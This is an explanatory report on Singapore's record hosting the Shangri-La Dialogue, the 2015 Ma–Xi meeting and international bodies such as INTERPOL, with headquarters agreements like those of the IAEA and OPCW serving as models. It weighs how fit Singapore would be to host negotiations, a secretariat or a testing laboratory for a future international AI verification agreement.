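# Singapore as a host of great-power meetings and international bodies, and as a possible seat for AI verification

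## Venues, host states and seats

Singapore, a city-state at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, has become a regular meeting place this century for governments that distrust one another. Defence ministers and generals from Asia, Europe and North America have gathered there almost every year since 2002 for the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference named after its hotel. In November 2015 Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou met there, the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan since the civil war divided the two sides in 1949. In June 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un also met there, in the first summit between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Several international institutions have permanent offices in the city, including the Secretariat of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, and a centre of INTERPOL,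 the international police organisation.

An international agreement to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems would need a venue for negotiations and a seat for whoever keeps the records afterwards. If the parties wanted verification, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence on whether each of them complies, they might also need laboratories and inspectors. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has close working relations with both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. How far its record supports the idea depends a good deal on the role, since a government that runs summits well may still be unsuited to guarding other states' secrets.

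### Singapore between the United States and China

Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, according to the government's *Overall Population* (2026). Of these, 3.68 million were citizens and almost 2 million were foreigners without permanent residence. The country's land area is about 700 square kilometres (Worldometer, *Singapore Population (LIVE)*, 2026), less than New York City's. Malaysia lies to the north and Indonesia to the south, and much of the shipping between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea passes the harbour.

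In June 2025, 75.5 per cent of Singapore's citizens were ethnic Chinese, 15.1 per cent Malay and 7.6 per cent Indian, according to official figures reported by Malay Mail (2025). The government restated its policy of keeping roughly these proportions in *What are the racial proportions among Singapore citizens?* (2026). The Chinese majority gives Singapore's officials a shared language and many family connections with both China and Taiwan. It has also made them wary of Singapore looking like an outpost of Beijing to its larger neighbours. Singapore opened diplomatic relations with China only in October 1990, after Indonesia had restored its own.

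Singapore's imports and exports together equal roughly three times its annual output, so a serious quarrel with either China or the United States would quickly hurt its economy. China is Singapore's largest partner in goods trade, and Singapore is one of the largest foreign investors in China. American companies are the largest foreign investors in Singapore.

Singapore leans towards the United States on defence, but the two have no alliance treaty and neither has promised to fight for the other. Under a 1990 memorandum, which the two governments renewed in 2019, American warships and military aircraft use Singapore's bases. Singapore also has an agreement with China on defence exchanges, which the two sides upgraded in 2019. Singapore is therefore neutral only in a loose sense. It lacks the legal status of neutrality that Switzerland and Austria have, and it is useful to rivals because it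 is on good terms with several of them at once. The United States, China and North Korea all have embassies there, and Taiwan has a representative office.

### Lending a place for a meeting and hosting an institution

A venue is where a meeting is held. The state that provides it must supply police, rooms and airport slots for some days, but has no lasting duties after the delegations leave. A host state is a state where an international body works, and it has continuing legal, financial and security duties towards that body. The body's seat is its permanent headquarters or main facility.

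Austria went from temporary host to permanent seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within five months in 1957. The agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was still being set up that July. An exchange of letters on 24 July, published as the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of Austria and the Preparatory Commission* (1957), settled the arrangements for its preparatory commission and first General Conference. The immunities in those letters were temporary, "pending" a headquarters agreement. The IAEA (1957) and Austria adopted that agreement on 11 December, and under it the permanent headquarters stays where it is unless the agency decides to move.

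That last point means that the host cannot simply change its mind. The same holds at The Hague, the seat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the 1993 chemical weapons ban. The agreement that the OPCW (1997) made with the Netherlands ends only if both parties consent. A host state that regrets its offer may have to live with the result for decades, including through changes of government and quarrels with the body's most powerful members, whereas a venue that regrets hosting a meeting has only a bad week.

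Singapore law treats international organisations and conferences separately. Under section 2 of the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* (Singapore Statutes Online), the President may grant an organisation standing protection by order. Under section 3, if there is doubt about the status of foreign delegates to a conference, the President may publish a list of names, and those people have the immunities of a foreign envoy while they remain on it. On its wording, section 3 covers only conferences that representatives of Singapore's government also attend. A meeting between two foreign governments alone would have to rely on other rules, such as the immunity that customary international law gives a visiting head of state.

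### What a headquarters agreement contains

A headquarters agreement is the treaty or contract between a host state and an international body that sets out the body's premises, immunities and protection. The Austrian and Dutch agreements are useful models because both are with organisations that verify arms commitments. The two agreements are very similar, although they were made forty years apart.

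Austria must ensure that nobody dispossesses the IAEA of its buildings, and the Netherlands must do the same for the OPCW. Austrian officials may not enter the IAEA's headquarters on duty without the Director General's consent, and the same rule applies to Dutch officials at the OPCW. Host-state law generally applies inside the headquarters, but each organisation may make regulations that override it. If the Netherlands and the OPCW disagree about whether a Dutch law conflicts with such a regulation, the regulation prevails until arbitrators settle the matter. In exchange, neither organisation may shelter people evading arrest.

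Archives and communications have even stronger protection. The archives of the IAEA and the OPCW are inviolable "wherever located", so a file in a hotel room or a courier's bag is as protected as one in the vault. For the OPCW, the protection extends to samples, equipment and computer data. Austria may not censor or intercept the IAEA's official correspondence, and both bodies may use codes and sealed bags.

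Privileges and immunities legally protect a body's staff, archives and premises from interference by the host state. The host state's courts cannot try officials for what they say or do in their official capacity, even after they have left the job. But the OPCW can face a civil claim over a road accident that its insurance does not cover, and it must waive an official's immunity where the immunity would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation. The host state provides police protection at the boundary of the premises, and gives the body the same priority for electricity, water and telephone service as its own essential agencies.

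Visas matter most to a body whose members are on bad terms. The Netherlands must let in delegates, officials and experts "whatever their nationality" and issue their visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. This applies even to people from states with which it has no diplomatic relations, and even if those states would not do the same for Dutch citizens.

Disputes go to arbitration. Under the OPCW's agreement, each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the President of the International Court of Justice makes any appointment that they fail to make. The tribunal's majority decision is final. The organisation therefore does not have to plead its case in the courts of the country it is in dispute with.

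Disputes over access to the United Nations in New York show that a host state may not keep these promises. Under the 1947 headquarters agreement, American authorities must not impede the travel of members' representatives to the headquarters, whatever the relations between the governments, according to The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?* (2026). But Washington has claimed a right to refuse visas on security, terrorism and foreign policy grounds. In 2025 it refused them to Palestinian officials, who represent an observer state at the UN, and the General Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let them take part by video (United Nations, 2025). Washington refused them visas again in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting* (2026). Full members have complained too. In May 2026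 Russia's ambassador said that a deputy foreign minister had not received a visa for a Security Council debate, as Aydogan's *Russia slams 'egregious' disrespect of US denying deputy foreign minister visa* (2026) reported.

The clause has some effect. In the same month as its second refusal of Palestinian visas, the United States admitted Iran's president and foreign minister during a war in West Asia, though it limited their travel and shopping. But the UN could not force it to issue a visa. When Washington refused one to Yasser Arafat in 1988, the General Assembly temporarily moved its session abroad, as the Palestinian news service IMEMC recalled in 2025, but the UN's seat stayed in New York. Singapore would have little reason of its own to shut out a member's diplomats. The more likely danger is that a great power would ask it to. A headquarters agreement would give Singapore a legal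 ground to refuse, but would not protect it from any retaliation.

Singapore already has some practice in giving these undertakings. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) bars public officers from entering INTERPOL's centre without the consent of INTERPOL's Secretary General or the centre's executive director. Under the 1948 Act, the President may give individuals no greater immunities than an international agreement requires, so a verification body would have to negotiate the protection it wanted for them in its treaty beforehand. Section 5 also lets the President withhold immunities from nationals of a state that does not grant the same to Singaporeans. The Dutch agreement rules this out for the OPCW, and a body with hostile members would presumably want Singapore to give up the option as well. Singapore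 need not be a member of the body, because the minister can add organisations to a schedule of the Act that already includes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Singapore has not joined.

### Four functions

"Hosting an AI agreement" could mean four rather different things.

A meeting place is where the parties talk, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did in Reykjavik in October 1986, when they spent two days on nuclear arms and left without a deal. Iceland supplied a house and some security for the meeting and had no role afterwards.

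A secretariat is the permanent staff that runs meetings, keeps records and administers an agreement. The Antarctic Treaty has one in Buenos Aires. It organises the yearly meeting and circulates the documents that member states exchange, while the states themselves inspect bases in Antarctica. Argentina has the legal duties of a host, but the office mostly holds papers that the parties have agreed to show each other.

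A testing laboratory brings material that may be secret onto the host's territory. At the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, analysts measure nuclear samples that inspectors have collected in member states. The IAEA has a separate agreement with Austria about these laboratories, which its board approved in 1982. The AI counterpart would be a laboratory that runs set procedures on a model to measure what it can do and how it behaves. The host's promises about imports would also matter. The Netherlands exempts the OPCW's official goods from all Dutch import and export restrictions, and Singapore's Act provides for a similar exemption, but neither government can waive a third country's export controls. A laboratory in Singapore that ran on American chips would still need American permission to get them.

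A verification body's inspectorate sends inspectors to sites in member states. The OPCW's inspectors leave from The Hague for chemical plants abroad, and the Netherlands, as host, must let them come and go with their equipment and samples. Their rights inside a foreign plant come from the chemical weapons treaty and the facility agreements that the OPCW makes with the states it inspects. The inspected states therefore bear most of the intrusion, while the host mainly has to guarantee free movement and the safety of what the inspectors bring back. According to *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición*, a legal study of the OPCW, the immunities of inspection teams and the protection of confidential information complicate such a body's legal position, but the OPCW has had almost no legal conflicts over them.

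The trust that members place in the host rises most between the secretariat and the laboratory on this list, because a laboratory puts the host state's police, power supply and intelligence service close to things that a member would not willingly show anyone.

### Five questions for each case

Much of the writing about Singapore as a host praises its efficiency. The praise is deserved but settles little. Five questions are more useful for judging how much a given case is worth as evidence.

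1. Who chose Singapore, and why? A convenient flight or a familiar hotel says little about trust. A deliberate choice over other candidates says more, particularly if the more suspicious of the guests made it.
2. What did Singapore pay or provide? A government may happily spend a large sum once, for the publicity, and hesitate to spend it every year.
3. What access or secrets did the guests entrust to it? Delegations at a summit bring their own guards, interpreters and secure telephones, and they take their papers home. A host can earn everyone's thanks without anyone having trusted it with anything.
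4. What did Singapore do when a great power pressed it? In many cases nobody did, and then the case has no bearing on the point, however smoothly it went.
5. What did the meeting or body achieve? Good hosting and good results are separate things, as Reykjavik suggests, and a failed negotiation is seldom the landlord's fault.

The record as a whole is also a selected sample. It leaves out the meetings that went to other cities, the bodies that never considered Singapore and the requests its government quietly turned down, so a list of five successes could come from six approaches or from sixty. Guests also pick a host for jobs they think it suits, so the record is a fair guide to how Singapore does those jobs but a poor guide to how it would do one it has never been offered. Studying comparable meetings and institutions that went to Geneva, Vienna or Hanoi would partly correct for this, because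 it would help show what those cities offered or what their guests were avoiding.

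## The Shangri-La Dialogue

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a three-day conference of defence ministers, generals and security scholars held in Singapore each year around the start of June. It has run every year since 2002 except 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The delegates meet in the Shangri-La Hotel, where Xi and Ma also met in 2015. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank founded in 1958 to research nuclear weapons, organises the conference. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2022) describes Singapore and its Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) as "host and facilitator".

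### A private organiser

Before 2002 Asia had no regular meeting of defence ministers. The American defence secretary William Perry and the Thai defence minister Chavalit Yongchaiyudh each proposed one in 1996, but neither proposal was adopted. Foreign ministers led the main official security forum, the ASEAN Regional Forum. John Chipman, who then ran the IISS, noticed at a security conference in Munich that Asian officials were getting little attention, and decided that Asia needed its own defence conference. In February 2001 he took the idea to Singapore's president, S. R. Nathan. Nathan offered the help of a local research institute until the IISS could manage alone, and the cabinet agreed that MINDEF would support the event. In 2004 the IISS opened a Singapore office to run it.

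A think tank, rather than the United States or China, chose Singapore. Governments have since approved the choice by attending, which is weaker evidence of trust than if they had picked Singapore over another city. About a dozen deputy ministers and ministerial representatives came to the first conference, including Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary.

The pandemic showed that the IISS, as organiser, formally decides whether the conference takes place, though health and border rules can leave it little choice. In May 2021 MINDEF announced that the conference would go ahead the next month, because the IISS had told the government that it "remains committed" to holding it, as The Edge Malaysia reported. The IISS then cancelled, citing Covid-19 restrictions (IISS, 2021).

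### Money and terms

In the year to September 2024 the Dialogue brought in £5.9 million, up from £5.5 million the year before, according to IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024). That was more than a fifth of the institute's income, excluding a one-off gift. IISS's conferences and lectures, which include a similar event in Bahrain, the Manama Dialogue, together earned £10.4 million, of which governments supplied £8.2 million. These events cost £7.4 million, including overheads, so they help to pay for the rest of the institute's work.

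The IISS publishes its government funding as a single total and does not give Singapore's share. It also reports that multi-year agreements guarantee a set level of income for its dialogues, but its contract with Singapore does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Singapore pays, how many years it has committed to or how it splits security costs with the IISS.

Documents leaked in 2016 showed that Bahrain's royal family had given the IISS £25 million and that the two sides had agreed to keep the funding of the Manama Dialogue secret. The IISS did not dispute the documents, but replied that all its contracts, including those with host governments, contain a clause asserting its independence. If that is true, its contract with Singapore contains one too.

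Singapore has backed the Dialogue for more than two decades, so its commitment looks solid in practice. The government bears some cost every year, whereas the host of a summit pays once. But the members of a treaty body could hardly accept unpublished terms, so the published headquarters agreements of the IAEA and the OPCW are better models for such a body.

### Speeches and private meetings

A head of state or government usually opens the conference with a speech at dinner. Emmanuel Macron of France did so in 2025, according to MINDEF's *Singapore To Host 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025). Over the next two days ministers make speeches on the record to the whole conference and take questions from the floor. Officials can speak more freely in smaller sessions, which are traditionally off the record.

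Much of the useful business happens in private meetings. A delegation might fit in 15 or 20 bilateral meetings of half an hour each. The 581 delegates at the 2024 conference held hundreds of government meetings on the sidelines. The IISS arranged more than 90 of these. Ng met 16 of his counterparts in 2022 and told parliament that officials joked about "speed-dating". Atsuko Kanehara, who attended in 2026 with the Japan Coast Guard's delegation, called the event a "gigantic meeting hub" in *IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2026).

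The conference issues no joint statement, so ministers commit to nothing by attending. Some use the weekend to sign agreements prepared elsewhere. In 2023 Singapore and Japan signed an agreement on transfers of defence equipment and technology, according to *Shangri-La Dialogue Sees Frank Discussion of Security Issues* in *Pioneer*, the magazine of Singapore's armed forces. In 2026 defence officials launched shared principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, and 17 countries had endorsed the principles by the end of the weekend (*Pioneer*, 2026). These are modest results, and Singapore had a direct interest in both.

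The most sensitive gathering of the weekend is probably a meeting of intelligence officials that the IISS does not run. Reuters reported in June 2023 that officials from about two dozen intelligence agencies had met at a separate venue in the city, with the American director of national intelligence attending and China among the countries represented. According to the report, Singapore's government organised the meeting and had discreetly held others like it for several years. MINDEF said only that intelligence officials at the Dialogue also meet their counterparts, and that it may help arrange this.

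If the report is right, this is the best evidence from the Dialogue that rival governments trust Singapore's officials themselves, because intelligence agencies care more than most guests about who controls the room they meet in. But they were trusting Singapore only with a few hours of conversation, in which they could choose what to say.

### Whom China has sent

China sent junior representatives in the early years. It began sending senior delegations in 2007, and its defence minister attended in 2011, 2019 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AsiaOne (2026), a Singapore news site.

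| Year | Head of the Chinese delegation | Talks in Singapore between the US and Chinese defence chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Lt Gen Zhang Qinsheng, deputy chief of the general staff | No Chinese minister present |
| 2008, 2010 | Lt Gen Ma Xiaotian, deputy chief of the general staff | No Chinese minister present |
| 2011 | Gen Liang Guanglie, defence minister | Yes, with Robert Gates |
| 2012–2018 | Officers below ministerial rank | No Chinese minister present |
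| 2019 | Gen Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes, with Patrick Shanahan (acting) |
| 2020, 2021 | No conference | None |
| 2022 | Gen Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes, with Lloyd Austin |
| 2023 | Gen Li Shangfu, defence minister | China declined |
| 2024 | Adm Dong Jun, defence minister | Yes, with Lloyd Austin |
| 2025 | Military experts and scholars | No Chinese minister present |
| 2026 | Maj Gen Meng Xiangqing, professor at the National Defense University | No Chinese minister present |

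Wei and Austin first met in person at the 2022 dialogue. The Australian and Chinese defence ministers also met that weekend, the first such meeting in almost three years, as Ng told parliament.

US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Chinese Defence Minister Li Shangfu both attended the 2023 dialogue, but China turned down an American request for talks. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing treated the sanctions as an obstacle to talks. The two men shook hands at the opening dinner but held no meeting.

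A year later MINDEF's *Singapore To Host 21st Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024) again listed the American and Chinese defence chiefs among the delegates. This time the two, Austin and Dong, talked for more than an hour, in the first in-person meeting between their countries' defence chiefs since November 2022. The Pentagon said afterwards that telephone talks between the two sides' military commanders would resume in the following months.

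Singapore and the IISS offered much the same thing in both years, but relations between Washington and Beijing had changed in the meantime, and China had a new defence minister. The Dialogue made it easy for the two countries' defence chiefs to meet, since neither had to travel to the other's capital or explain why he was in Singapore, but it did not remove an objection that one of them already had.

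### The 2026 meeting

The 23rd Dialogue ran from 29 to 31 May 2026. MINDEF expected 44 countries and 54 ministerial-level delegates, with Tô Lâm, Vietnam's president and Communist Party leader, as the opening speaker, according to its *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). The large American delegation included the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, according to Asian Defence Journal's *Singapore Hosts 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). China again sent no minister. Meng's group came from the research institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the navy, and the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* called it the lowest-level Chinese delegation since 2007.

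Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, now titled Secretary of War, said of Dong in his speech, "I wish my counterpart was here at this conference," and added that he looked forward to other chances to communicate about incidents at sea and in the air. In 2025 he had used Dong's absence as a taunt ("We are here this morning, and somebody else isn't") and had described China as a potentially imminent threat. This time he spoke of "rightful alarm" at China's military build-up but said that Washington wanted a stable equilibrium, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator in the American delegation, found the speech too conciliatory.

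The two men had already met that month in China, during Trump's visit to Xi, so their governments were still in contact even though they did not meet in Singapore. The Chinese officers who did come could still ask questions. Senior Colonel Zhao Weibin of the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked Hegseth what "constructive strategic stability" would mean for relations between the two armed forces, and Hegseth spoke of mutual respect and communication. But Zhao, a researcher, could not negotiate, and his question carried less weight than a minister's would have.

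Chinese delegates played down the minister's absence. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, told AsiaOne that the minister had missed the event before and that academic delegations were nothing new, though he conceded that the level was "relatively low this time". There was precedent, since a general from the Academy of Military Science led the delegation in 2017 and 2018. Yang Yujun, a former spokesman of the Chinese defence ministry, went further in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), saying that sending any kind of delegation was normal because the Dialogue is a "track 1.5" event, which mixes officials with scholars.

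Outside observers suggested other motives. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought China was trying to avoid tough questions, which would have included tensions over Taiwan and the corruption purges in the Chinese armed forces. The purges would have been especially awkward at the Dialogue because Wei and Li, the ministers who spoke there in 2022 and 2023, were both expelled from the Communist Party for corruption in 2024. Diplomats told AsiaOne that Beijing may have wanted to avoid a repeat of Hegseth's 2025 speech. That might explain the second absence but not the first, because China had decided to keep its minister at home in 2025 before Hegseth spoke. Analysts in the Hürriyet Daily News report thought China was showing the confidence of an established power that felt little need to answer for its actions in public.

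These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted. In all of them, speaking publicly in Singapore had a drawback for a Chinese minister that a meeting at home did not. The private meetings that make the Dialogue useful come with public appearances, and a government that dislikes the public appearances may give up the private meetings too. Organisers of talks on AI could avoid this problem by leaving out the speeches and the press.

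### How neutral the platform is

Ng told parliament that the Dialogue gives countries an "open, neutral and regular platform" to exchange views. Bilahari Kausikan, a veteran Singapore diplomat who sits on the IISS's advisory council, told AsiaOne that its main purpose had always been to anchor the United States in Southeast Asia by bringing the US defence chief to the region at least once a year. He said a Chinese minister's attendance would be "nice but not essential".

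Much of what happens around the conference supports Kausikan. The American defence secretary traditionally speaks first on the opening morning. Malay Mail reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong used Hegseth's 2026 visit to emphasise Singapore's longstanding support for the American presence in the region. The US Department of War's *Readout of Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's Meetings* also stressed the strength of the partnership. According to MINDEF's *FPDA Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Five Power Defence Arrangements* (2026), Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, hosted a breakfast for his partners in the Five Power Defence Arrangements, under which Singapore has worked with Australia, Britain, Malaysia and New Zealand since 1971. Singapore has no comparable arrangement with China.

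The organiser leans the same way. The trustees that the IISS listed for 2024 included a former French armed forces minister, a former British national security adviser and John Brennan, a former director of the CIA. None came from China. That year Japan's government gave £6 million to endow a research post on nuclear arms control at the institute's Singapore office. None of this is improper, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the conference as somebody else's event.

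There is also evidence on the other side. In 2024 Dong combined the Dialogue with an introductory visit to Singapore's defence ministry, according to Pioneer's *A Call for Peace at Shangri La Dialogue*. In 2026 Chan met the secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping led by China and Russia, according to MINDEF's *Minister for Defence Strengthens Defence Ties with Counterparts*. The organisers also wanted a Chinese minister to attend. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, a delegate, told Global Times that they had hoped to have both defence chiefs. The newspaper also reported that the IISS had scheduled China's defence minister to speak at a Sunday session on China's partnerships in the region. The session fell through when he did not come.

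Yang replied that any delegation is normal. That is fair as a point of protocol, since the format does not require a minister, but less convincing as an account of what happened. China had sent its minister to three Dialogues in a row, the IISS had kept a slot for him, and Zhou, on the Chinese side, admitted that the level of the delegation had fallen. If China decides to treat the Dialogue as a scholars' conference, that also changes what the Dialogue is, whatever the organisers intend.

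China's absence has not stopped other countries from sending ministers. MINDEF counted 37 ministerial-level delegates in 2022, 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and 54 were expected in 2026. Its definition is broad, and the IISS counted only 32 government ministers in 2024. Other countries evidently come for their own reasons, many of them to see the Americans or each other. Singapore can therefore count the Dialogue a success without China, as Kausikan openly acknowledged, but an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on China taking part.

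The case is weak evidence of how Singapore behaves under pressure, because China's lower attendance is a mild form of disapproval. Singapore carried on with the conference, and having a private organiser probably helps it do so. When the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, attacked China in a speech there in 2026, Singapore could point out that the speech was his and that the IISS had set the programme. A host state that ran a treaty's secretariat would have less distance from what its guests did.

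### The Beijing Xiangshan Forum

China has its own defence conference, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. The China Military Science Society held the first in Beijing in October 2006. The forum met every two years until 2014, when it became annual, and it took that name in 2018. In September 2026 Reuters described it as a tightly scripted rival to the Shangri-La Dialogue. China's defence chief spoke at the forum that month, a few months after missing the Dialogue.

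Attendance at the Xiangshan Forum is nearly the reverse of recent attendance in Singapore. Countries in the region tend to send ministers to Beijing, while Western governments usually send fairly junior delegations. China, the host, is also one of the two powers whose rivalry the guests come to discuss, so an American defence secretary who attended would be a guest at the rival's own event.

Singapore does better than Beijing on this comparison, because the defence chiefs of both powers came to the Dialogue in five different years. But China now needs Singapore less as a place to explain its defence policy to Asia. Given the choice, it will often prefer a forum it controls to one where foreign delegates question its minister. It would face the same choice over AI, because it has founded an international AI body in Shanghai.

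### Artificial intelligence at the Dialogue

The clearest work on AI linked to recent Dialogues has been on its military use. InDiplomacy reported that Singapore and the United States signed a memorandum on defence innovation on the sidelines in 2024. It aims to apply commercial technologies, including AI and autonomous systems, to problems such as drone defence and maritime security. The IISS also held a workshop on advanced technology that year in Singapore for defence organisations from 17 countries. In 2026, however, defence spending and how much each country was willing to do for regional peace dominated the discussions, according to Iau and Lim's *Shangri-La Dialogue*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*.

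The memorandum makes Singapore a partner in one side's military AI. It is narrow in scope and does not prevent Singapore from hosting talks, but Chinese negotiators would surely know about it. The Dialogue also gathers the wrong people for much of what an AI agreement would cover. Defence ministers could discuss military uses of AI there, but an agreement would have to monitor the laboratories and data centres of the companies that train the most powerful models, and in most governments defence ministers do not regulate those companies.

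## The Ma–Xi meeting of 2015

Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou met in a ballroom at the Shangri-La Hotel on the afternoon of 7 November 2015. They shook hands for 81 seconds in front of some 600 journalists, as Ma recalled ten years later in a post translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2025). They then talked for about an hour, had dinner and flew home the same evening.

Neither government recognised the other as a state. Ma's party, the Kuomintang, had lost the civil war, and China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, a position it calls the one-China principle. Ma described the relationship as "mutual non-recognition of sovereignty, and mutual non-denial of governing authority", meaning that each side accepted in practice that the other ran its own territory. This made it hard for either leader to visit the other's capital or use the other's title.

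### From Manila to Singapore

Ma had hoped to meet Xi at an annual summit of APEC, which Taiwan belongs to as Chinese Taipei. According to Takeuchi Takayuki, of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, Ma's government expected that meeting at a multilateral event would calm its critics at home. But China objects to a sitting Taiwanese president attending APEC, and Taiwan usually sends a retired official. China turned down a meeting at the summit it hosted in 2014.

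The subject came up again in October 2015, when Zhang Zhijun, head of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, met Andrew Hsia, head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, in Guangzhou. Hsia told reporters that Zhang raised it. Hsia proposed the APEC summit in Manila that November, but Zhang called it unsuitable. Hsia then suggested Singapore, recalling the talks the two sides had held there in 1993, and Zhang replied, "We can consider this." Goh's (2015) *Straits Times* reports, *China and Taiwan to hold historic summit in Singapore*, give this account and add that China's dispute with the Philippines over the South China Sea probably ruled out Manila anyway. Hsia himself said Beijing rejected Manila because it feared that an international summit would make Taiwan look like a separate state (*Manila was Taiwan's first choice as venue for historic presidential summit*, South China Morning Post).

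This account may be too simple. According to the Taipei District Prosecutors Office (2017), the Mainland Affairs Council said on 4 November that the two sides had discussed the place and the titles for more than a month, but the Guangzhou meeting had taken place only three weeks earlier. Chang Hsien-yao, a former deputy head of the council, also claimed that the two sides had planned meetings in 2014, in Singapore or on the Taiwanese island of Kinmen. The Taipei Times' *Officials dismiss reported Ma, Xi meeting agreement* (2015) reported that officials in Taipei had dismissed his earlier claim of an agreement to meet.

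Both sides then asked Singapore for help. *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries on the announcement* (2015), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirmed the joint request and described Singapore as a "close and longstanding friend" of both that was happy to "be the venue". Some accounts credit Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong with bringing the two sides together, but Hsia says he and Zhang found the place themselves.

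Xi was already in Singapore on 6 and 7 November for a state visit marking the 25th anniversary of diplomatic relations, while Ma flew in for the day. The ministry stressed that their meeting was "separate" from the visit. Takeuchi thought the timing could seem humiliating for Taiwan, because Ma was arriving during celebrations of Singapore's ties with Beijing.

Meeting in a third country also helped Ma at home. Asked whether he was breaking a 2011 promise not to meet China's leader, he said he had meant a meeting on the mainland, according to a transcript in Taiwan Next's *Ma-Xi Meeting*. Newspaper accounts described the promise as broader.

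### Protocol

The two sides needed a way for their leaders to meet as equals without either recognising the other's state. They used a series of small arrangements, few of which required much from Singapore.

| Device | Purpose | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| "Mister", and "leader of Taiwan" and "leader of mainland China" | To avoid the title of president | The two sides |
| No national flags or official titles at the hotel entrance | To keep China's flag from greeting Ma | The hotel, with help from Singapore's government |
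| Xi stayed at the St. Regis instead of the Shangri-La | To avoid making Xi look like the host at the venue | China |
| Xi spoke first in public, and Ma first in private | To share the advantage of going first | The two sides |
| Separate press conferences and press releases | To avoid a joint text | The two sides |
| A round dinner table and a split bill | To avoid having a host at dinner | The two sides |

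Ma said in a 2016 lecture that the two sides had agreed on "Mister" within a minute. The lecture led to an accusation that he had leaked state secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case because both governments had already made the details public. The two governments explained the title differently, each in terms it could defend to its own public. Ma said it gave the two leaders "real parity and dignity", while Zhang called it a pragmatic arrangement under the one-China principle.

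The separate press conferences also let each side present itself in its own way. Zhang spoke for China, and Hsia attributed Xi's absence to Chinese custom, according to the Taipei Times' *Taipei, Beijing negotiate ‘one China’ principle*. Ma then appeared behind a nameplate with his title and the flag of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Chinese state television had already broadcast Xi's opening remarks and cut away before Ma's.

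Singapore provided security and a venue outside both leaders' home territory. It could not treat them identically, because it had diplomatic relations with Beijing but not with Taipei. Xi received the honours of a state visit. A deputy director from Singapore's foreign ministry and a member of parliament met Ma at the airport, and the Taipei Times' *Omissions, slights mark Ma’s historic Xi meeting* (2015) noted his low-key arrival. Taiwan's foreign ministry replied to critics that the two greeters had come on behalf of Singapore's government.

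Lee made up for some of this after the dinner. He invited Ma to tea, which delayed Ma's flight by more than an hour, and then posted a photograph on Facebook calling him an old friend and "President Ma Ying-jeou". Chen (2015) reported on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday that neither government had announced the tea beforehand. Lee had received Xi as a head of state that same day, so this courtesy to Taipei carried some risk.

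### The Wang–Koo talks of 1993

An earlier cross-strait meeting in Singapore had produced more documents. From 27 to 29 April 1993, Wang Daohan and Koo Chen-fu met on the 26th floor of an office building on Alexandra Road. Wang led China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits and Koo led Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation, semi-official bodies that let the two governments deal with each other without official contact. Cheyne Chiu, the foundation's secretary-general, said at the time that both sides preferred "a neutral third country" because meeting on either side's territory would be "awkward", and that the choice of Singapore was unanimous.

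Wang and Koo signed four documents. One set rules for checking notarised certificates, which people needed for matters such as inheritance. Another covered inquiries and compensation for lost registered mail, a third set a timetable for regular contacts between the two bodies, and the last was a joint agreement summarising the talks. Singapore signed none of them and had no duty to ensure compliance.

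Once the two sides were comfortable with each other, they no longer needed Singapore to host their talks. Wang and Koo met again in Shanghai in 1998. Talks lapsed the following year, after Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called relations with China "special state-to-state relations". They resumed in Beijing in 2008, soon after Ma took office. By November 2015 the two sides had signed 23 agreements under Ma, according to Taiwan's Office of the President's *President Ma holds press conference for local and international journalists* (2015). They negotiated these in their own cities. Singapore was useful for two first meetings, in 1993 and 2015, that neither side could easily have held at home.

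### What the 2015 meeting produced

Ma had announced in advance that he and Xi would sign nothing and issue no joint statement. The most concrete result was a hotline between Hsia's and Zhang's offices, which Ma proposed and Xi accepted. It opened at the end of December. Ma also raised the missiles China had deployed opposite Taiwan. Xi told him they were not aimed at the island, and Ma said afterwards that he was not very satisfied with the answer.

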